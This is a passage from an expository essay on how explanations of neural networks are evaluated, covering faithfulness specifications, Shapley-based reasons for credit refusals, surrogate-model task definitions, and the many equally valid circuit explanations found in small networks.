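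The difficulty of the test also depends on what the explanation covers, because the evaluator derives the predictions from the explanation itself. Like earlier work, Kim and colleagues distinguish precision, the share of these predictions that are right, from generality, how much of the network's behaviour the explanation covers. Suppose one explanation is only that the network sleeps when its energy runs out. This applies to 10 of 100 game states and is right in all of them. Another describes the network's whole strategy, applies to 80 states and is right in 60. The first has a precision of 100% and the second 75%, but the second correctly predicts six times as many actions.

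Kim and colleagues' main score measures only precision, so an explanation that makes vague or overly cautious claims can score higher than an informative one. They separately report a rating of how informative each explanation is, and suggest also testing every explanation on the same set of game states. That would make the tests equally hard, but it could penalise a good answer to a narrow question for leaving out the rest of the network's behaviour.

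### Right predictions from a wrong account

Prediction is a good public test of objectiveness. Anyone who can run the network can repeat the test without trusting the explanation's author or an expert's idea of what the network should do, and the network's outputs can show that the explanation is wrong. The test works for maps, rules and written reasons, as long as someone first states what they imply.

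But an explanation can also lead to correct predictions without being true. Kim and colleagues found this when testing explanations of models that predict diabetes, credit risk and reoffending. The evaluator had to predict whether a change in the data would raise or lower the model's output, so guessing would score 0.5. The evaluator scored 0.74 with explanations from a language model that used no explanation method, and 0.70 with FAX. The language model could rely on general knowledge, such as the link between high blood glucose and diabetes, which the trained models had mostly learned too.

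To check this, Kim and colleagues removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the models. The language model's general knowledge stayed the same, but its score fell to 0.68 according to the paper's text, or 0.60 in its table. FAX scored 0.71.

A better test uses inputs for which rival explanations imply different outputs, such as horse pictures without the watermark. But someone has to think of the rival explanation first, and the test can't distinguish between two accounts of the network's internal steps that imply the same output for every input.

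A failed prediction can also be misleading, because a correct explanation may measure something other than what the reader is predicting. The two-feature network from the background section had an output of 0.9 and exact Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.3. A reader might subtract these from 0.9 and predict outputs of 0.4 without feature 1 and 0.6 without feature 2. The real outputs are 0.3 and 0.5, even though the Shapley values are correct, because a Shapley value is not the effect of removing one feature from the full input.

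## Must the purpose be fixed before an explanation can be right?

Someone who uses Shapley values to predict the effect of removing a feature can be wrong even when the values are computed correctly, because Shapley values measure something else. Three recent proposals generalize this point. According to each, nobody can call an explanation right or wrong until someone has stated what it is supposed to tell people. The proposals differ in what has to be stated and in how they justify this requirement.

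### What a test has to specify

Shanklin and colleagues start from the conflict between tests that remove features. They show that eight published tests are built from the same three parts, which together they call a faithfulness specification:

- the comparisons, which are the altered inputs to run the model on
- the assessment rule, which scores the model's response to each altered input
- the aggregation rule, which combines these scores into one number

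In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation e of the model's output for input x is

$$\text{Faith}_\Sigma(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega;s)\bigr]$$

Here s is the model's score, ω is a comparison drawn from the distribution ν, ℓ is the assessment rule, 𝒜 is the aggregation rule, and Σ is the whole specification.

Comprehensiveness is easy to write in this form. In the earlier example, a classifier gave the review "Terrific, well made" a score of 0.9 for "positive". If an explanation highlights "well", the only comparison is with the review without that word, which scores 0.6. With one comparison there is nothing to average, so the assessment is the drop of 0.3. An explanation that highlights "terrific" gets an assessment of 0.1.

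Infidelity needs more comparisons. Suppose a method gives the three words attributions of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and each comparison removes one word. The model's output actually drops by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The assessment is the squared error of the predicted drop, negated so that higher is better. The three scores are therefore −0.01, 0 and 0, which the aggregation rule averages to about −0.003. Infidelity uses the explanation to predict the drop, whereas comprehensiveness uses it to choose which altered input to try.

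Shanklin and colleagues add conditions to keep the parts separate. For example, nobody may choose the comparisons by looking at the model's scores, and the assessment may use only the scores for the original and altered inputs. A rebuilt test must also rank every pair of explanations the same way the original test does. Tests that change the network, such as ROAR, which retrains it, don't fit this form.

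A test can meet all the conditions and still not be sensible. For example, reversing the sign of comprehensiveness produces a test that meets them all but gives higher scores to explanations that highlight words that make no difference to the prediction. A specification makes clear what a test measures, but someone still has to argue that this is worth measuring.

### Why the tests disagree

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons why the tests disagree. Researchers may have rival concepts of faithfulness, as people do of fairness. They may share a concept but, because it is too general to test, fill in the details differently. Or they may agree on exactly what to measure and make different errors in measuring it.

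Measurement error can't explain the film-review case, because sufficiency and comprehensiveness both have exact values there, yet different words score best on each. To rule out rival concepts, Shanklin and colleagues point out that all eight tests check whether a claim about the model agrees with the model's scores. The tests differ in how they define the claim, which comparisons they check it on and how they combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers share a concept but specify it differently.

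Shanklin and colleagues' argument against rival concepts is partly circular, because their conditions admit only tests that use this standard. Someone who thinks an explanation has to match the network's internal steps has a rival concept, but the framework excludes it from the start. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to tests of attributions and highlighted features.

Their stronger argument doesn't depend on rebuilding any tests. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate. Highlighting the word "well" could mean that the score depends on it, or that the word is enough to support the score. The highlighting doesn't show which is meant, so the claim has to come from how people use the explanation. When two tests give conflicting results, a developer should therefore ask which claim users will rely on, rather than which test is best in general.

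### Reasons for refusing a loan

American law requires lenders to explain credit refusals faithfully, so Shanklin and colleagues use these refusals to see how far a real purpose determines the specification. The duty to state the principal reasons for a refusal dates from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the act, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that the duty applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the act and the official interpretation still apply.

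The rules don't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons. As examples, the official interpretation says a lender may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These methods can give different reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 12 for credit history, while those who just passed average 15 and 20, and all applicants average 20 and 19. The first method picks credit history, where the applicant is 8 points below average, and the second picks income, where the applicant is 10 points below.

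Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, propose a procedure for more complicated models. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Group related features into factors that a notice can name, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
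3. Calculate how much higher the refused applicant's log-odds of default are.
4. Divide this difference among the factors using Shapley values, with the reference applicant as the baseline.
5. Name the factors with the largest shares.

Nair and colleagues say that "any reference point will work for our methodology". The arithmetic works with any reference point, but the choice can change which reason ranks first. Suppose each missed payment adds 0.5 to the log-odds, and each ten percentage points of available credit in use adds 0.2. An applicant has missed three payments and uses 80% of the available credit. Compared with an excellent customer who has missed none and uses 10%, missed payments contribute 1.5 and credit use contributes 1.4. Compared with a borderline customer who has missed one and uses 20%, missed payments contribute 1.0 and credit use contributes 1.2, so credit use becomes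 the main reason.

Lenders commonly use a reference with the best or nearly the best values. Nair and colleagues think percentiles such as the median are more reasonable. They also discuss using the point on the approval boundary closest to the applicant, which shows the smallest changes that would have led to approval. But the boundary is an estimate, and each applicant would have a different reference, which may be hard to explain to customers.

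Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting favours a reference close to the standard for approval. A notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and one of its purposes is to show people where they fell short. One of the two official methods also compares the applicant with people who just passed. These are good reasons not to use an excellent customer as the reference. However, the other official method uses all applicants, so the rules allow the borderline reference but don't require it.

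The setting gives less guidance on factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use raise the log-odds by 4, but only when both are present. Past delinquency raises them by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
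| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help more. If the recorded figure for credit use was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it. This conflicts with another purpose of the notices, to let people find errors.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this method attributes none of it to either factor. Shapley values would divide the penalty between them. Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice open, because the rules don't require lenders to say how much each factor contributed and don't settle how to count joint effects.

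They also rebuild the bank's procedure as a faithfulness specification. Suppose there are m factors and a notice names k of them. Each comparison gives a group of d factors, but never all m, the reference applicant's values. Let Δ be the resulting fall in the log-odds, and let h be the fraction of the notice's k factors that are in the group. Choosing the k largest shares ranks notices in the same way as the correlation between Δ and h, if each group has a weight proportional to

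$$w_d=\frac{1}{d\,(m-d)\binom{m}{d}}$$

A notice scores well if the log-odds fall further when the group contains more of the factors listed in the notice. The weights determine how often each group comes up, so choosing them means choosing which hypothetical applicants matter, and a lender should be able to defend that choice.

How to group the features is another choice. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large share for a group of fields about revolving credit doesn't show whether the problem was high use, a high balance or a low limit. A group's share also doesn't generally equal the sum of its fields' separate shares. For example, if three fields raise the log-odds by 6 only when all are present, each gets 2. If the lender combines two of them into one factor, that factor gets 3, not 4, and the remaining field also gets 3. The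 shares add up exactly in every version, so this doesn't show that the reference or the grouping was appropriate.

### From what people need to know to a tested method

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to settle such choices before they design a method. They complain that popular methods consist only of an algorithm, which leads to "circularity where the method defines the problem it solves". They propose six steps instead:

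1. Find out what users and other affected people need to know.
2. Turn these needs into precise problems and formal requirements.
3. Design methods that solve the problems.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the methods meet the requirements.
5. Test them on data with known answers.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness and ease of understanding.

Haufe and colleagues follow this order in parts of their own research on suppressor variables. A physician may want to know which measurements are related to a disease. The researchers formalize part of this need as the statistical association property, then use mathematics and artificial data to check whether methods such as Pattern satisfy it.

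The weakest step is turning a need into a formal requirement. Haufe and colleagues concede that no formal check can show that a requirement captures what people wanted, and they recommend that teams from several disciplines seek agreement on it. For example, a method that meets their own requirement could pass every later step and still miss genes that matter only in combination.

Their proposal also covers questions that a faithfulness specification cannot. Under the conditions of Shanklin and colleagues, a test scores an explanation only by what the model does. The physician wants to know whether a feature is related to the disease, which is a fact about patients, so an explanation could pass every such test without answering that question.

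### Explanations as simplified models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes further in making the task precise. It treats an explanation as a surrogate model, which is a simpler model that answers questions about the network. A task has three ingredients:

- a distribution μ of questions, or queries, such as "What happens to the output if this unit is switched off?"
- a set ℰ of admissible explanations, such as linear formulas or circuits
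- a measure D of how wrong an answer is

The risk of an explanation e is its average error over the questions:

$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\bigl[D\bigl(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here ℭ stands for the network together with the inputs of interest, q(ℭ) is the true answer to question q, and S_e(q) is the answer obtained from explanation e. The best explanation is the one with the lowest risk. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest risk, apart from differences the researchers have agreed to ignore.

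The two-feature network from the background section shows how the right explanation depends on the task. Removing feature 1 lowers the network's output by 0.6, removing feature 2 lowers it by 0.4, and removing both lowers it by 0.8. Suppose an explanation assigns one number to each feature and predicts each drop by adding the numbers for the removed features. Suppose also that questions about the three drops are equally likely and that D is the squared error.

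| Questions | Admissible pairs | Best explanation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove either feature alone | Any | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 |
| Remove either feature alone | Those that add up to 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Remove either or both | Any | 0.533 and 0.333 | 0.0044 |
| Remove both | Any | Every pair that adds up to 0.8 | 0 |

The Shapley values, 0.5 and 0.3, are the single best explanation for one of these tasks, tie with infinitely many other pairs for another, and are not the best for the remaining two. Anyone who does the calculation for a given task will get the same result, whatever they hoped to find. This is what the paper means by calling explanation an "objective inference problem" once the three ingredients are fixed.

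Fixing the task doesn't guarantee a single answer, though. If the only question is what happens when both features disappear, infinitely many pairs are equally good. The paper recommends reporting the whole set, because choosing one pair would be arbitrary.

The paper uses the same framework to separate four kinds of mistake that people often confuse. First, a researcher may have too little data to find the best explanation, which is the only one of the four problems that more data helps with. Second, even the best admissible explanation may fit poorly, as when no pair of numbers predicts all three drops. Third, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Fourth, the researcher may answer one question and make a claim about another, for example by showing that a probe can read a concept from a network's activity and then claiming that the network computes it.

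Each of the three proposals asks for something different:

| Proposal | What someone must state | What the explanation is checked against | What justifies the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness specification | Comparisons, assessment rule, aggregation rule | The model's scores on altered inputs | The form of the explanation, the rules that apply and their purpose |
| Six-step process | The information needed and a formal requirement | Mathematical analysis and cases with known answers | Agreement among users and experts |
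| Surrogate model | Questions, admissible explanations, error measure | The network's behaviour, including after changes to its internal units | The purpose of the research |

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even a well-chosen example can have several equally good explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so they could check every possible circuit. They ran each circuit without the rest of the network, and 85 reproduced the full network's answers perfectly.

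They then looked for logic gates that matched the activity of the units in each circuit. A unit could be computing "both inputs are 1", for example, or "at least one input is 1". The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

They also worked in reverse, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places where each might run. To test a match, researchers run the network on one input but replace part of its activity with that from another input. They make the corresponding replacement in the algorithm and check whether the two outputs agree. Both algorithms passed every test, with 159 different matches between their steps and the network's units.

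Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way but describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Most of the explanations they found were incompatible. For example, a network could determine whether exactly one of two inputs is 1 by checking that at least one is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". Both methods produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

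Larger hidden layers made the problem worse. As they grew from two units each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match of the other kind. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

These networks are far from realistic, and two binary inputs provide very few cases for ruling explanations out. Networks that learned several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, although the number barely fell beyond four functions. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. These results don't show how many explanations a large language model has, but anyone who claims to have found the circuit for some behaviour should say which alternatives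 their tests excluded.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example of how better questions can rule out alternative explanations. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone is enough to produce the right output.

| Circuit | Right output with the other units switched off? | Right prediction if someone sets A to 1? | Right prediction if someone sets B to 1? |
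|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Yes | Yes | No |
| B only | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three circuits (A alone, B alone, and both together) pass the usual test, which switches off everything outside the circuit. A preference for small circuits rules out the one with both units, but nothing could justify choosing between the other two, because A and B play identical roles. However, if X is 0 and someone sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only B predicts 0. If the test also includes interventions like this, only the circuit with both units is always right.

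Adding questions can only reduce the number of perfect explanations. The questions to add are obvious in this example, but in a large network, backup routes may operate only in some situations, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal them.

### Is a relative explanation still objective?

If correctness depends on the task, a decision need not have one explanation that is correct for every purpose, but correctness is still not a matter of opinion. The four tasks for the two-feature network have different answers because they are different questions, and the network's outputs determine each answer. A map that viewers like is not more correct for that reason, unless the error measure includes how much viewers like it.

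Zhang and colleagues' narrow definition of objectiveness then applies to only one kind of task. A map proportional to the Shapley values has the right proportions if the task is to divide an output by Shapley's rules from a stated baseline, but it can be wrong for a user who wants to know what happens when a feature disappears.

Human judgement moves from the explanation to the choice of task, where it can do just as much harm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* admits that its framework doesn't stop people from choosing a task that favours the explanation they prefer. Haufe and colleagues likewise mention that developers can make a method look faithful by picking a metric that favours it, and that a company can exploit disagreements between methods to justify almost any explanation. In the credit example, a lender that wants to avoid mentioning missed payments could pick the borderline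 customer as its reference and name credit use instead, while reporting every calculation correctly.

The paper proposes reporting the task so that readers can see which parts of a result are assumptions. For example, if a researcher considered only three circuits, the best one may look unique because the list was short. Reporting helps other researchers, who can repeat the analysis with a longer list. It is less useful to a refused applicant, who sees two reasons on a letter and can't compare them with the reasons another reference would have produced.

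Someone other than the provider therefore needs to fix the task, or at least check that the provider fixed it before knowing the results. A regulator could require lenders to use one reference policy for all applicants. For research, the paper suggests preregistration, in which scientists publish their analysis plan before carrying it out. Both measures make it harder to choose a task because it gives the desired answer, though neither shows that the chosen task is the right one.

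### Does the network run one algorithm?

A realist about explanations would object that this confuses what people want to know with what is true. On this view, a network runs one particular algorithm, whatever anyone's purpose, and an explanation is right if it describes that algorithm. For example, whether a horse classifier relies on a watermark doesn't depend on who is asking.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers that its argument doesn't require rejecting realism. A realist who wants to find the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, and identifiability is the question of whether the evidence can do so. In the example with units A and B, the realist would say the network uses both, and the richer set of questions leads to the same conclusion.

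This is a good answer to a realist who claims to have found the algorithm, but it doesn't show whether there is only one to find. There is one exact computation, because anyone with the weights can write it out step by step. An explanation has to be simpler than that, and a realist still has to say which simplification counts as the algorithm. Some simplifications are false, such as one that doesn't mention the watermark when the network depends on it. Others may accurately describe different aspects of the same computation.

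Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for those who want a unique answer. Under one, an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states or give a causal reason for leaving some out. They also consider that no criterion may be enough. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

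A pragmatist would accept an explanation as long as it helps people predict or control the network. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over a method that critics said could misrepresent a network's mechanism by activating normally dormant pathways. The method's defenders replied in part that its explanations still allowed people to predict and manipulate the network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues think that stating the goal clearly resolved the dispute.

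But pragmatists also have a reason to care about rival explanations, because explanations that have led to the same answers so far can lead to different answers to the next question. Suppose a developer wants to remove a behaviour from the network with units A and B, and a standard test has confirmed that the circuit with only A reproduces it perfectly. The developer deletes A, but the network behaves as before because B still produces the same output. The paper cites McGrath and colleagues, who saw this when they removed seemingly important components and other parts of the network compensated.
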